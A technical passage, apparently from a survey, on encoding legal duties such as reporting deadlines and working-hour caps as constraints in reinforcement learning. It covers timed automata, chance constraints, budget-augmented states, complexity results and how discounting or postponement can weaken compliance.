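The automaton above counts days with a separate state for each day. With hourly steps, a 72-hour deadline needs 72 states, plus "no duty", "filed" and "breached". A timed automaton replaces those 72 states with a single "report outstanding" state and a clock. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) brings timed automata into reinforcement learning as timed reward machines, which also issue rewards.

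Every clock advances with time. A transition can have a guard, a condition that compares clocks with whole-number constants, and the machine may take the transition only when the guard is true. A transition can also reset clocks to zero. For the three-day report, the incident resets a clock *x* and moves the machine to "report outstanding". A successful filing with *x* ≤ 3 moves it to "filed". If *x* reaches 3 without a successful filing, the machine moves to "breached". A lower bound such as *x* ≥ 30 can encode a compulsory 30-day waiting period.

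The machine can issue a lump sum on a transition, which can represent a fine, and a continuing amount for time spent in a state, which can represent interest on a late payment. The agent chooses how long to wait along with each action, and the machine discounts later rewards by elapsed time rather than by the number of decisions.

A clock could run forever, which would make the number of states infinite. But if *M* is the largest constant in any guard, each guard is either true for all clock values above *M* or false for all of them, so Roy and colleagues replace those values with a single symbol. In whole-number time, each clock then has *M* + 2 possible values, and a machine with *k* clocks has (*M* + 2)^*k* clock settings. The product MDP is finite, so it has an optimal policy that needs no randomisation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to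 this policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls suitably.

The clock shortens the description of the duty but does not reduce the number of states. For the 72-hour deadline, the counting automaton has 75 states. A machine with a clock has only four ("no duty", "report outstanding", "filed" and "breached"), but each combines with 74 clock values, which makes 296 combinations. Many of these are unnecessary because, for example, the clock's value is irrelevant before any incident.

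Roy and colleagues also limit how long the agent may wait before an action. They prove that this does no harm if waiting always carries a penalty and the remaining return stays positive. A firm that earns money from ordinary work while a report is outstanding does not meet the first condition, so a designer would have to check separately that the limit does no harm.

In continuous time, an optimal policy may not exist. Roy and colleagues give an example in which the guard requires a wait longer than zero, and every moment of waiting reduces the return. A wait of 0.1 earns about 11.13, and shorter waits bring the return arbitrarily close to 11.3 without reaching it. With whole-number clocks, the agent has to wait zero or one full unit. Both are outside the permitted interval, so no policy earns a positive return.

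One solution is to use finer time steps, but this increases the number of values each clock can take. Roy and colleagues instead group clock values that satisfy the same guards and let the agent choose waiting times very close to whole numbers. They prove that this can get arbitrarily close to the best return, but only when the discount factor is close enough to 1. Many legal deadlines are set in whole days or hours, so whole-number clocks will often be enough.

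Their experiments use two small standard environments. In one, a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, and in the other, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. The table shows the machines with the most product states in each setting.

| Environment | Time | Product states | States explored | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 500 states | Whole-number | 127,500 | 910 | 50 seconds |
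| Frozen lake, 64 states | Whole-number | 13,056 | 1,693 | 40 seconds |
| Taxi, 500 states | Continuous | 23,358,000 | 2,990 | 84 seconds |
| Frozen lake, 64 states | Continuous | 2,242,368 | 5,763 | 85 seconds |

In the largest case, the agent visited about one in 8,000 product states. Roy and colleagues explain that most combinations of location, machine state and clock value can never occur. Learning can therefore take far less work than the total number of product states suggests, at least when a duty has a predictable sequence of stages.

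Reusing experience also improved learning. The clock does not affect the environment, so the program can use one real move to compute what the machine would have done at other clock values or after other waits. In the working example, a failed attempt on day 1 would also provide an example of a failed attempt on day 3, when failure is a breach. In both environments, agents trained with these extra examples earned higher returns and finished sooner.

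Another test shows that an agent may fail to learn a duty even when the state records it correctly. The taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 units of time, visit a certain place within the next 15, and complete the trip within another 15. Two versions of the agent had the same memory but different rewards. The agent did not reliably learn theFULL sequence when it was rewarded only for completing it, but it learned all three stages when it was also rewarded for each one.

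### One clock, several clocks or a fixed schedule

Timed reward machines allow any number of clocks, each with its own resets. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single clock that starts with the run. The method expresses each task in a temporal logic with time intervals, translates it into an automaton for infinite runs, and takes the product of that automaton and the robot's environment. If the robot reaches a place too early or too late, the automaton enters a failure state and stays there.

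In the first test, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit one square between steps 5 and 10 and another between steps 15 and 20. It learned to do this both with and without a penalty for each move. A harder test used a 10 × 10 grid and windows of steps 10 to 15 and 25 to 30. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and the robot observed its true position with probability 0.9. The learned policy succeeded in about 90% of trials.

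The 90% result contradicts the claim by Wang and colleagues that every run of a policy derived from the product meets the time limits "by construction". The learner can see the deadline in the product, but a robot that slips at the wrong moment still misses it. In the simulation, the agent also observes the automaton's state, although a robot unsure of its position could not always know whether it had reached the required square. For a legal duty, the equivalent assumption would be that the firm always knows whether it has complied.

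Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single clock is restrictive when different events need independent or overlapping time windows. Legal duties often need such windows, for example when a second incident occurs before the first report is due. A clock that starts with the run gives the current date, but the memory must also record when each incident occurred. With resettable clocks, each incident can start its own clock.

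Meng and colleagues avoid multiple clocks by fixing a schedule before the run begins. Their program proposes a time for each subgoal, such as reaching region A at step 35 and region B at step 120, and uses the agent's value estimates to pick a promising schedule. The agent then needs only the step count, its place in the sequence and the flags. The method succeeded in 86.5% of cases with a simulated drone, but in only 61.6% with a four-legged robot.

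However, the method does not cover either-or requirements, or requirements that something must always eventually happen. The general reporting duty, □(*i* → (*f* ∨ ○*f* ∨ ○○*f*)), contains both. At every step, either no incident has occurred or a report must follow within the deadline. A program cannot schedule the report in advance if the time of the incident is unknown. In the working example, the incident always occurs at the start of day 1, so a fixed schedule could satisfy the duty.

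### How the memory grows

Suppose a firm receives at most one customer request a day, and each needs a separate reply within 30 days. For each of the last 30 days, the memory must record whether a request from that day is still open. That makes up to 2³⁰ settings, or just over a billion, not counting the state of the environment. If each request had its own clock instead, thirty clocks with 32 values each would have 32³⁰ settings, about 10⁴⁵, most of which are impossible or duplicate others with the clocks in a different order.

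If one action answers all open requests at once, the agent needs to know only the age of the oldest, because meeting the earliest deadline meets all the others. The memory then has 31 settings, one for no open request and one for each number of days, from 1 to 30, that the oldest request may have left. The translation from formulas produces this simplification automatically. For example, if one report is due within two days and another within three, and the same filing counts for both, the remaining duty is (*f* ∨ ○*f*) ∧ (*f* ∨ ○*f* ∨ ○○*f*), which is equivalent to *f* ∨ ○*f*.

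So the memory can differ by a factor of about 35 million depending on whether one reply discharges several duties. The designer has to settle this legal question before choosing the memory.

A count of open requests would be enough to track the deadlines if one request arrived every day and the firm always answered the oldest first. When arrivals are irregular, the count does not show when each request is due. Five open requests might all have weeks left, or one might be due today.

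The same calculation applies to caps. For a cap of 60 hours in a calendar week, the memory must hold the day of the week and the total so far, from 0 to 60 whole hours, which gives 61 × 7 = 427 settings. The total returns to zero when a new week begins, so the agent doesn't need to store how the earlier hours were distributed.

A limit over any seven consecutive days requires much more, because the memory must hold each of the last six daily totals separately. If each total is between 0 and 11 whole hours, there are 12⁶ = 2,985,984 settings. The two drivers below have both worked 50 hours, but their positions tomorrow are very different:

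| Driver | Hours on the last six days, oldest first | Hours available today | Hours available tomorrow after working 10 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 11, 11, 11, 6, 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 6, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 10 | 0 |

Tomorrow, 11 hours drop out of driver A's seven-day period, while none drop out of driver B's.

A designer can save memory by rounding each day's hours up to 0, 4, 8 or 12, which leaves 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Rounding up never allows an unlawful shift, but it forbids some lawful ones. After five nine-hour days, a driver's recorded total would be 60 hours, though she has worked only 45. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the lost hours are worth.

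### Automata as constraints for neural networks

Basic Q-learning stores a value for every pair of state and action, which becomes impractical with millions of memory settings. A neural network can instead take the six daily totals as numeric inputs and estimate values for combinations that were not in its training data. The convergence proof for the table-based method no longer applies, so the designer has to rely on experiments.

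*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gave an early general framework of this kind. A translation function converts each step of the environment into a symbol. An automaton updates its state with each symbol, and another function assigns a cost to each automaton state. The neural network receives both the automaton's state and the environment's. Any pattern that a finite automaton can recognise can therefore serve as a CMDP constraint. One example forbids an agent from moving left, right, left and right in succession.

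A cost that appears only at a breach gives the learner little guidance beforehand. Quint and colleagues therefore offer an optional extra cost that is added as the automaton approaches a breach and subtracted as it moves away. For the reporting duty, the agent would incur a small extra cost each day the report was outstanding, and the accumulated amount would be subtracted on filing. These adjustments follow a standard form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

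Quint and colleagues tested the framework with a Lagrange multiplier in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Adding the automaton's state reduced the cost accumulated during training in 11 of 12 environments. They report that their method was at least as good on both reward and cost, and better on one, in 6 of the 12, when cost is accumulated over all of training. Their figures show it ahead on both measures in only 4 when cost is measured by violations in the last 25 episodes.

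The constraint in these tests concerned the distance to the nearest hazard, which an agent can judge from the current state, so the improvement is weak evidence about duties that need memory. The tests on Atari games did use constraints that need memory. In *Breakout*, an agent trained with the automaton and a fixed penalty made the forbidden pattern of left-right moves 0.0008 times per 100 steps, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary agent. But the ordinary agent received no penalty, so we cannot separate the effect of the memory from that of the penalty. The forbidden pattern was also only four moves long.

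Quint and colleagues also tried blocking any action that would move the automaton directly into a breach. This filter eliminated violations when they used it during evaluation, because the agent always had a permitted alternative. It would work badly for the three-day report, because ordinary work causes an immediate breach only on day 3. The filter would therefore not force the agent to file until the last day, when an attempt still fails 20% of the time.

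In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, a more recent version of this approach, Manganaris and colleagues divide an automaton's transitions into those that lead to permanent failure and those that make progress. They use the first group to define the constraint for each stage of the task and the second to define the subgoals, which they also add to the state. When a robot fails to reach a subgoal, the program relabels the attempt as a success at reaching wherever the robot ended up, so the robot can learn from failures even though it receives the task's own reward only at the end.

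Manganaris and colleagues also replace the long sum of costs that the learner has to predict in a standard CMDP. They give each step a safety value, which is negative when the agent violates the constraint, and have the learner predict the lowest value still to come. The learner then mainly has to judge whether a violation lies ahead, which is closer to the legal question of whether a breach will occur.

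They compared the method with two earlier ones on five tasks and three simulated robots. In the nine task-robot combinations with a safety constraint, their method succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, while neither of the others exceeded 15%. The 60% is an average over five training runs, and its spread is consistent with three runs that always succeeded and two that never did. In the six combinations without a safety constraint, one of the earlier methods, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal, often had a similar success rate and was clearly better in one case (98.8% against 83.8%).

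Without relabelling, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. On the tasks with constraints, replacing the lowest safety value with a sum of costs reduced success from 75.4% to 4.6%. However, the summed version used discounted costs for safety violations, and Manganaris and colleagues did not test a cost applied only at the first breach. None of the tasks had a deadline, so a designer would have to add counting states or clocks for the three-day report.

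The safety limit also needs care when outcomes are random. Manganaris and colleagues recommend a limit of zero for all tasks. Suppose a designer assigns −1 to a breach and 1 to every other step. If the probability of a breach during a run is *p*, the expected lowest value is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, which is above zero whenever *p* is below one half. A limit of zero would thus permit breaches in almost half of all runs. To allow breaches in at most 2% of runs, the designer would have to raise the limit to 0.96.

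## How strictly a duty binds: on average, with high probability, or in every run

Once the state records a duty, the designer can treat a breach as an ordinary cost and limit it. So far the limit has applied to the expected total cost, which is an average over runs. A regulator who examines one firm sees a single run, which may be much worse than an average of 0.02 breaches suggests.

### Five readings of a limit

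Write D for the total cost of a run, *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T, and *d* for the limit. Researchers use "the constraint holds" in at least five senses:

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[D] ≤ *d* |
| Probability of breach (a chance constraint) | P(D > *d*) ≤ δ |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR_α(D) ≤ *d* |
| Compliance in every run (almost surely) | P(D ≤ *d*) = 1 |
| Compliance at every moment of every run (an anytime constraint) | P(*c*₁ + … + *c*_t ≤ *d* for every *t*) = 1 |

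Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst runs. With α = 0.95, it averages over the worst 5%. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, describe its use as a constraint. The standard definition is

CVaR_α(D) = min over ν of ( ν + E[ max(D − ν, 0) ] / (1 − α) )

where the best ν is the cost at which the worst runs begin. The name is not used consistently. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, apply it to the expected excess over the limit, E[max(D − *d*, 0)], which averages over all runs.

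Suppose a firm must answer customer requests on time. The cost is the number of late replies in a year, and the limit is 10. The table compares five policies.

| Late replies in a year | Expected total | Probability of more than 10 | Average of the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every run | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 20 in half of runs, otherwise none | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 1,000 in 1% of runs, otherwise none | 10 | 1% | 200 |
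| 2,000 in 1% of runs, otherwise none | 20 | 1% | 400 |
| 12 in 1% of runs, otherwise none | 0.12 | 1% | 2.4 |

A policy that leaves 1,000 customers waiting in one run out of a hundred, and none in the other 99, meets a limit of 10 on the expected total. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) makes the general point that a limit on an expected value gives no guarantee against extreme violations.

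A chance constraint with δ = 2% rejects the policy that exceeds the limit in half of runs. It accepts all three policies in the last rows, including the one with 2,000 late replies that the expected limit rejects, because it depends only on how often runs exceed the limit, not on the size of the excess. A limit of 10 on the average of the worst 5% of runs rejects both policies with very large totals but still accepts 12 late replies in 1% of runs. Only the policy with 10 late replies in every run always complies.

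The last two readings in the list of formulas differ when a cost can be negative. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose limit is the size of its tank. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a route can end with a total below the limit even though the car ran out of fuel partway. Similarly, a firm that spends its clients' money on Tuesday and replaces it on Friday has still broken a law that requires the money to be there at all times. When no cost is negative, the running total never falls, so the two readings are equivalent.

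The phrase "at every moment" is also ambiguous when a duty allows some probability of breach. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applies the probability limit to each moment separately. If a different 2% of runs is short of money on each of three days, every day meets a 2% limit, but 6% of runs contain a breach.

### A breach that happens at most once

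For the three-day report, most of these differences disappear. A breach has a cost of 1 and can happen only once, so a limit of 0.02 on the expected undiscounted cost is also a 2% limit on the probability of breach. Conditional value at risk adds nothing either. If the probability of breach is *p*, the average cost over the worst 5% of runs is *p*/0.05, up to a maximum of 1, so capping that average at 0.4 also limits *p* to 2%. This measure becomes useful when breaches differ in size, for example when the cost is the number of days by which a report is late.

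The expected number of breaches in a run is at least as large as the probability that the run contains any. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to turn a limit on the probability of an unsafe run into a limit on expected cost, which standard algorithms can handle. They note that meeting the expected-cost limit is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the original one. If 1% of runs contain ten breaches each and the rest contain none, the probability of a breach is 0.01, which meets a limit of 0.02, but the expected number of breaches is 0.1, which exceeds it.

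All of these probabilities come from a model, which may be wrong. In the working example, the best policy under the 2% limit tries on day 1 with probability 0.625. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, that policy breaches the duty in 5.1% of runs. To guard against such errors, *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* requires the chance constraint to hold for every probability distribution within a set distance of the estimated one. In the working example, a designer could similarly require a breach probability of at most 2% for any success rate from 0.75 to 0.85. The agent would then have to try on day 1 with probability 0.91, and its expected loss of work at a success rate of 0.8 would rise from 2.475 to about 3.05.

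### Late breaches and discounting

Discounting loosens a limit more for later breaches. With γ = 0.99, a breach at step 500 counts about 0.7% as much as one at the start. Under a limit of 0.02 on the expected discounted cost, an agent can breach the duty once with certainty at any point after step 390 and still meet the limit.

How soon this happens depends on the length of a step. Suppose a firm must keep a record for six months. With one step per day, deleting it on day 180 counts about 17% as much as deleting it on day 1, so the 2% limit permits the later deletion with a probability of up to 12%. With one step per hour and the same γ, a breach after six months counts for almost nothing. A designer who shortens the steps to represent a deadline more precisely can thus remove the reason to meet it, unless they also move γ closer to 1.

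Mestres and colleagues measure the damage for a limit that also shrinks with time. In their construction, a run has T + 1 steps and each step receives an equal share of the tolerated probability δ. The designer discounts these shares in the same way as the costs. Without discounting, meeting this limit guarantees a breach probability of at most δ. With discounting, the guarantee weakens to δ multiplied by

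κ(γ) = ( 1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵀ ) / ( T + 1 )

For γ = 0.99 and T = 500, κ is about 30, so a nominal risk limit of 2% guarantees only that the actual risk is at most about 60%. An agent reaches 60% by taking all its risk at the last step.

The designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the allowance by κ, but this makes the limit very strict early on. In the same example, the probability of a breach at the first step could then be at most about 0.013%. Removing the discount would be simpler, but Mestres and colleagues found that training worked better with γ below 1 and a smoothed version of the cost.

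A designer can also discount rewards and costs at different rates. Sootla and colleagues define the two rates separately and leave the safety cost undiscounted in all experiments with their own method. Leaving the cost undiscounted works when runs end. For runs that never end, Yu and colleagues point out that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the same limit on the long-run average. The section on duties with no end date covers this problem.

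Chance constraints have the same weakness if their budget is above zero. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires a run's discounted total cost to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.01, a single breach of cost 1 after step 460 doesn't exceed the budget. With a budget of zero, any breach exceeds it, however late, so the constraint limits the probability of a breach to at most δ.

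### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

An agent that must stay within a limit in every run needs to know how much of the limit it has used. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without this information can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose, for example, that acting earns 1 and uses either 0 or 1 unit of the limit with equal probability, and the limit for two days is 1 unit. An agent that cannot see how much it has used may act on only one day, earning 1, because acting on both might use 2 units. If it can see its past use, it can act on day 1, act again on day 2 if day 1 used nothing, and earn 1.5 on average.

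Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget *z* to the state. It starts at *d*, and each step updates it by

*z*_{t+1} = ( *z*_t − *c*_t ) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 1, the update is plain subtraction. A truck driver with 60 hours for a calendar week has 50 left after a ten-hour shift. This is the running total from the previous section, counted downwards.

The method then changes the objective so that the agent receives the ordinary reward while *z* is at least zero and an infinite loss once *z* is negative. A policy with any chance of overspending has an infinite expected loss, so a policy with a finite expected loss stays within the budget almost surely, meaning in every run apart from events of probability zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for the changed problem has a finite expected loss, it is also optimal among the policies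 that comply almost surely.

A computer cannot train with infinite losses, so the method instead assigns a large finite loss *n* to each step after the budget runs out, which weakens the guarantee. Sootla and colleagues show that the optimal values approach those of the infinite version as *n* grows, but they concede that the policies may not in some settings. In their tests on a simulated double pendulum, raising *n* from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which they attribute to numerical problems.

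In the same environment, agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier met the limit on average but went far over the budget in some runs, because they pursued the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Movement in this environment is deterministic, and only the starting position varies. The agent with the remaining budget in its state performed best overall.

On a simpler pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues trained three standard algorithms with the remaining budget and reported that all test runs stayed within it. They tested each algorithm with five training runs of 100 trials. Even treating each algorithm's 500 trials as one sample, zero violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, so the result cannot show compliance "with probability one". In Safety Gym, the set of robot tasks with hazards, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also does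 nothing to prevent violations during training, which matters if an agent learns while handling real cases.

Tracking the remaining budget helps when legal limits change. Sootla and colleagues trained one agent with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested it at 40 and 80. It stayed within both budgets without retraining. A company could similarly train one scheduling agent for both the 60-hour and 70-hour driving limits, although the agent would need separate memory for the 70-hour limit's eight-day period.

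### When no policy can comply

In the working example, no policy complies in every run, since even filing from day 1 leaves a 0.8% chance of breach. If a breach carries an infinite loss, every policy therefore has an infinite expected loss, and an agent that never files scores the same as one that files from day 1. The theorem of Sootla and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes that some policy has a finite loss. McMahan and Zhu assign such a problem a value of minus infinity, and their algorithm returns "Infeasible".

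That answer helps a designer before deployment, but an agent with a report due can't act on it. If the loss from a breach is finite, the agent can choose when to start. Suppose a breach adds a one-time loss of 200 units, the value of *n* in most of the double-pendulum tests. The average total loss is then 3.24 + 0.008 × 200 = 4.84 for starting on day 1 and 1.2 + 0.04 × 200 = 9.2 for starting on day 2. The agent therefore starts on day 1, which also gives the lowest possible probability of breach. The section on where per-step penalties fail and where they suffice covers how Jiang and colleagues relate penalties of this kind to the various risk limits.

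Another option is to set the limit at the lowest attainable level, here 0.8%, or to minimise the probability of breach first and then choose the policy with the highest reward among those that achieve the minimum. The firm can also change the environment, for example by submitting each report through a second, independent channel that also works 80% of the time. The probability that all attempts over three days fail would then drop to 0.0064%, but not to zero.

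### How hard compliant policies are to compute

When a limit applies on average and the policy may randomise, linear programming can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the best policy is harder when the limit must hold with high probability or in every run.

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, even with a single state, two actions, and known whole-number costs and rewards. The proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. With two or more constraints, finding any compliant policy is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose value is within any given margin of the best.

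These results describe the worst case and depend on costs with many digits. McMahan and Zhu also give an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of digits is small compared with the size of the problem, because the agent can reach only a manageable number of different totals. Working hours recorded in whole hours meet this condition. One benefit of the anytime reading is that the best policy never needs to randomise, as it typically does under expected and chance limits. One drawback is that a small change in the limit can have a large effect. A driver with ten-hour shifts can work six under a 60-hour cap but only five under a 59.9-hour cap.

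McMahan's 2025 paper extends the positive results to expected, chance and almost-sure constraints, including versions that apply at every moment. In its method, the agent divides a risk budget among possible futures. In the working example with a limit of 0.02, an agent that tries to file on day 1 can assign no risk to the 80% of cases in which it succeeds and a risk of 0.1 to the 20% in which it fails, since 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If it fails, trying again on days 2 and 3 leads to a breach with probability 0.04, which is within 0.1. If the agent instead does ordinary work on day 1, it starts day 2 with a budget of only 0.02, which is less than the 0.04 it needs. An agent that may not randomise must therefore start on day 1.

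In McMahan's method, the state holds the expected cost or the probability of breach that the agent may still accept, and the agent chooses how to allot this budget. In *Sauté RL*, the state instead holds the cost that the agent may still incur in the current run.

The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states, actions and steps. It requires a cost criterion that a program can compute backwards from the last step, under some regularity conditions, and costs bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size. For any margin ε > 0, the algorithm then either reports correctly that no policy complies or finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best compliant one and exceeds the limit by at most ε. With *m* constraints, *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, its running time is of the order of

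H^(6m+1) × S^(4m+2) × A × (range of costs)^(3m) / ε^(3m)

This bound is polynomial only if *m* is fixed. A tenfold increase in the number of states multiplies it by a million with one constraint and by ten billion with two. For a chance constraint, *S* must also include the possible running totals. McMahan proves that the dependence on *m* is unavoidable in general, because if the number of constraints grows as a power of the problem's size, finding a policy that violates them by at most ε is NP-hard for any ε.

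The margin ε means something different under each reading. A policy that exceeds a 60-hour cap by ε is in breach. The exception is when costs are whole numbers and ε is below 1, because any total of at most 60 + ε is then at most 60. Under a chance constraint, ε also applies to the tolerated probability, so a 2% limit with ε = 0.001 may become 2.1%.

A body of regulation contains many duties, so the growth with *m* is a serious obstacle. A designer can merge duties into one constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to the first breach of any of them. But the state must still track every duty, so *S* grows instead. The theorems also assume known transition probabilities, which a firm would usually have to estimate.

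### Shortening the horizon after a violation

All five readings add up costs and compare the total with a limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each state and action a continuation probability α between 0 and 1, which is 1 when there is no violation and lower when there is one. In the experiments, α = exp(−*kc*), where *c* is the size of the violation and *k* sets the severity. The learner multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α, so a violation with α = 0.5 halves the value of the current step and of everything that follows.

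The calculation is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at each step and ending the agent's rewards at the first failure. In the version Milosevic and colleagues use for their main experiments, the simulation continues after that failure. They prove that the method solves a constrained problem in which the agent must still be "alive" at a random time with at least a given probability. The random time is *t* with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so the constraint averages survival over time and gives later steps less weight. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier η, the constrained problem reduces to adding η to the reward at every step as a bonus for surviving.

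The method does not limit the total cost in general. Milosevic and colleagues show that even in a problem with two states and two actions, the survival probability can stay fixed while the total cost grows without bound. This happens because each breach removes less value than the one before. With α = 0.1 for each breach, the first removes 90% of the value of the future, the second 9% and the third 0.9%. An agent that has already committed a few breaches therefore has little incentive to comply with the law.

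A breach near the end of a run also loses the agent little reward, because little of the run remains. In the working example, a breach occurs at the end of day 3, so even with α = 0 and no survival bonus, it removes only the value of that day's work. An agent that never files keeps the 3 + 1 = 4 units from the first two days. Filing on day 3 also earns 4, and starting earlier earns less, so the agent has no reason to file. To give it one, the designer would need a survival bonus or a longer run in which the firm has later income at stake.

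Milosevic and colleagues designed the method for a different kind of limit, such as the forces on a walking body, where a violation means the current movement is going wrong. They tested it on three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles and compared it with an existing method that adjusts the penalty for effort during training. They measured the share of the walking cycle that matched human movement.

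| Simulated humanoid | Stochastic decision horizons | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The results are about equal, but on the largest model the new method reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million. Each figure comes from three training runs, taken at the method's best point in training, so small differences mean little.

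The tests on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later set of robot tasks with hazards, are more relevant to legal limits because each task has a budget for total cost. The new methods reduced violations substantially compared with an unconstrained agent and kept competitive rewards. On a task with a car and buttons, however, one version either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward when tested at different fixed severities. On another task, neither version met the budget of 25 after one million steps. One version did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3 and a spread of 11.4, so some of its training runs may still have exceeded the budget. Milosevic and colleagues state that their method certifies neither individual actions nor a total budget, so including the remaining budget in the state suits a legal cap better.

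### Whether any rate of breach is acceptable

Choosing δ = 2% seems to permit an agent to break the law in one case out of fifty. On one view, legal rules don't allow this. The duty to report applies to each incident, and reporting on time in other cases does not help the people affected by a late report. McMahan and Zhu make a similar argument about safety, that a policy's good average does not help an agent that comes to harm. Sootla and colleagues add that a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be enough.

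The opposing view is that every agent will breach at some rate because of uncertainty. Websites fail, so no policy in the working example can meet a breach limit of zero. Some rate of breach remains even if the designer doesn't specify one. If a firm has 100 incidents a year and always files from day 1, its probability of at least one breach that year is still about 55%. A designer who treats a year as one run and demands compliance in every run therefore sets a requirement the firm cannot meet. Sootla and colleagues accept that their own criterion can be too restrictive for some applications and call the choice a matter of design.

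The working example separates the unavoidable risk of a breach from the extra risk taken to save work. Both sides call each of these a tolerated rate. Filing from day 1 leads to a breach in 0.8% of runs, and no policy can do better. The best policy under the 2% limit adds 1.2 percentage points of risk and saves 0.765 units of work, or about 64 units for each additional breach. It waits on day 1 in 37.5% of runs, and three-quarters of its breaches occur in those runs. A firm that breaches after choosing to wait cannot say that it did everything possible, as it could after three failed attempts, and can only argue that the work saved was worth more than the added risk.

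The strict view is persuasive for the second kind of breach but offers no way to handle the first. Laws often deal with the first kind by excusing particular cases. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline, for example, applies "where feasible", so it depends on what the firm could have done in that case, not on how often it reports late. A percentage limit cannot express that condition. To respect it, a designer can minimise the probability of breaching the duty before considering reward. In the working example, this means filing from day 1 and losing 3.24 units of work instead of 2.475.

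Such a strict priority can mean a great deal of work for a tiny reduction in risk, and the law may not require it. If the designer chooses a higher limit, δ is still only a model setting and does not change liability. Each late report remains a breach, with whatever consequences the law attaches to it.

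## Duties with no end date

The working example ends after day 3, but some duties continue indefinitely. A safety duty forbids something forever, such as disclosing professional secrets under Article 54 of the GDPR. A liveness duty requires something repeatedly, such as inspecting a machine for as long as the firm uses it.

Let *b* mean that someone discloses a secret and *v* that the firm completes an inspection. The safety duty is □¬*b*. The liveness duty is □◇*v*, "always eventually *v*". It requires another inspection after every step, so an endless run must contain infinitely many inspections.

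A single disclosure proves a breach of secrecy, but no finite record can prove either a breach of □◇*v* or compliance with it. After 10,000 days without an inspection, the firm could still start inspecting every day, and after a long record of inspections, it could stop for good.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call a formula finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. The table applies this test to four duties.

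| Duty | Formula | Can a finite record prove a breach? | Can it prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect within the first three days | *v* ∨ ○*v* ∨ ○○*v* | Yes | Yes |
| Never disclose a secret | □¬*b* | Yes | No |
| Inspect at some point | ◇*v* | No | Yes |
| Inspect again and again | □◇*v* | No | No |

Only the duty in the first row is finitary.

### Postponement and recurring deadlines

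If no finite record can prove a breach, an agent can always put the duty off. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, give an example in which this leaves no best policy. The agent moves back and forth between two states and earns 1 on every second step. Its duty is to move eventually to a third state, where it stays forever and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves after ten rounds earns about 4.16, and one that leaves after twenty earns about 4.67. Each extra round raises the total toward 4.74, but only an agent that never leaves reaches that limit, and it violates the duty.

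A designer can prevent postponement by adding a recurring deadline:

□( *v* ∨ ○*v* ∨ ○○*v* )

Suppose the firm must now inspect at least once in every three consecutive days. This is a safety duty, because three consecutive days without an inspection prove a breach. The memory needs four settings: three, two or one days left, and "breached". A deadline of 365 days after the last inspection needs 366 settings if each step is a day. A duty to inspect once in each calendar year needs about twice as many, because the memory must hold both the date and whether the firm has inspected that year. It is also a weaker duty, because a firm that inspects on 1 January of one year and 31 December of the next complies in both years, even though the inspections are almost two years apart.

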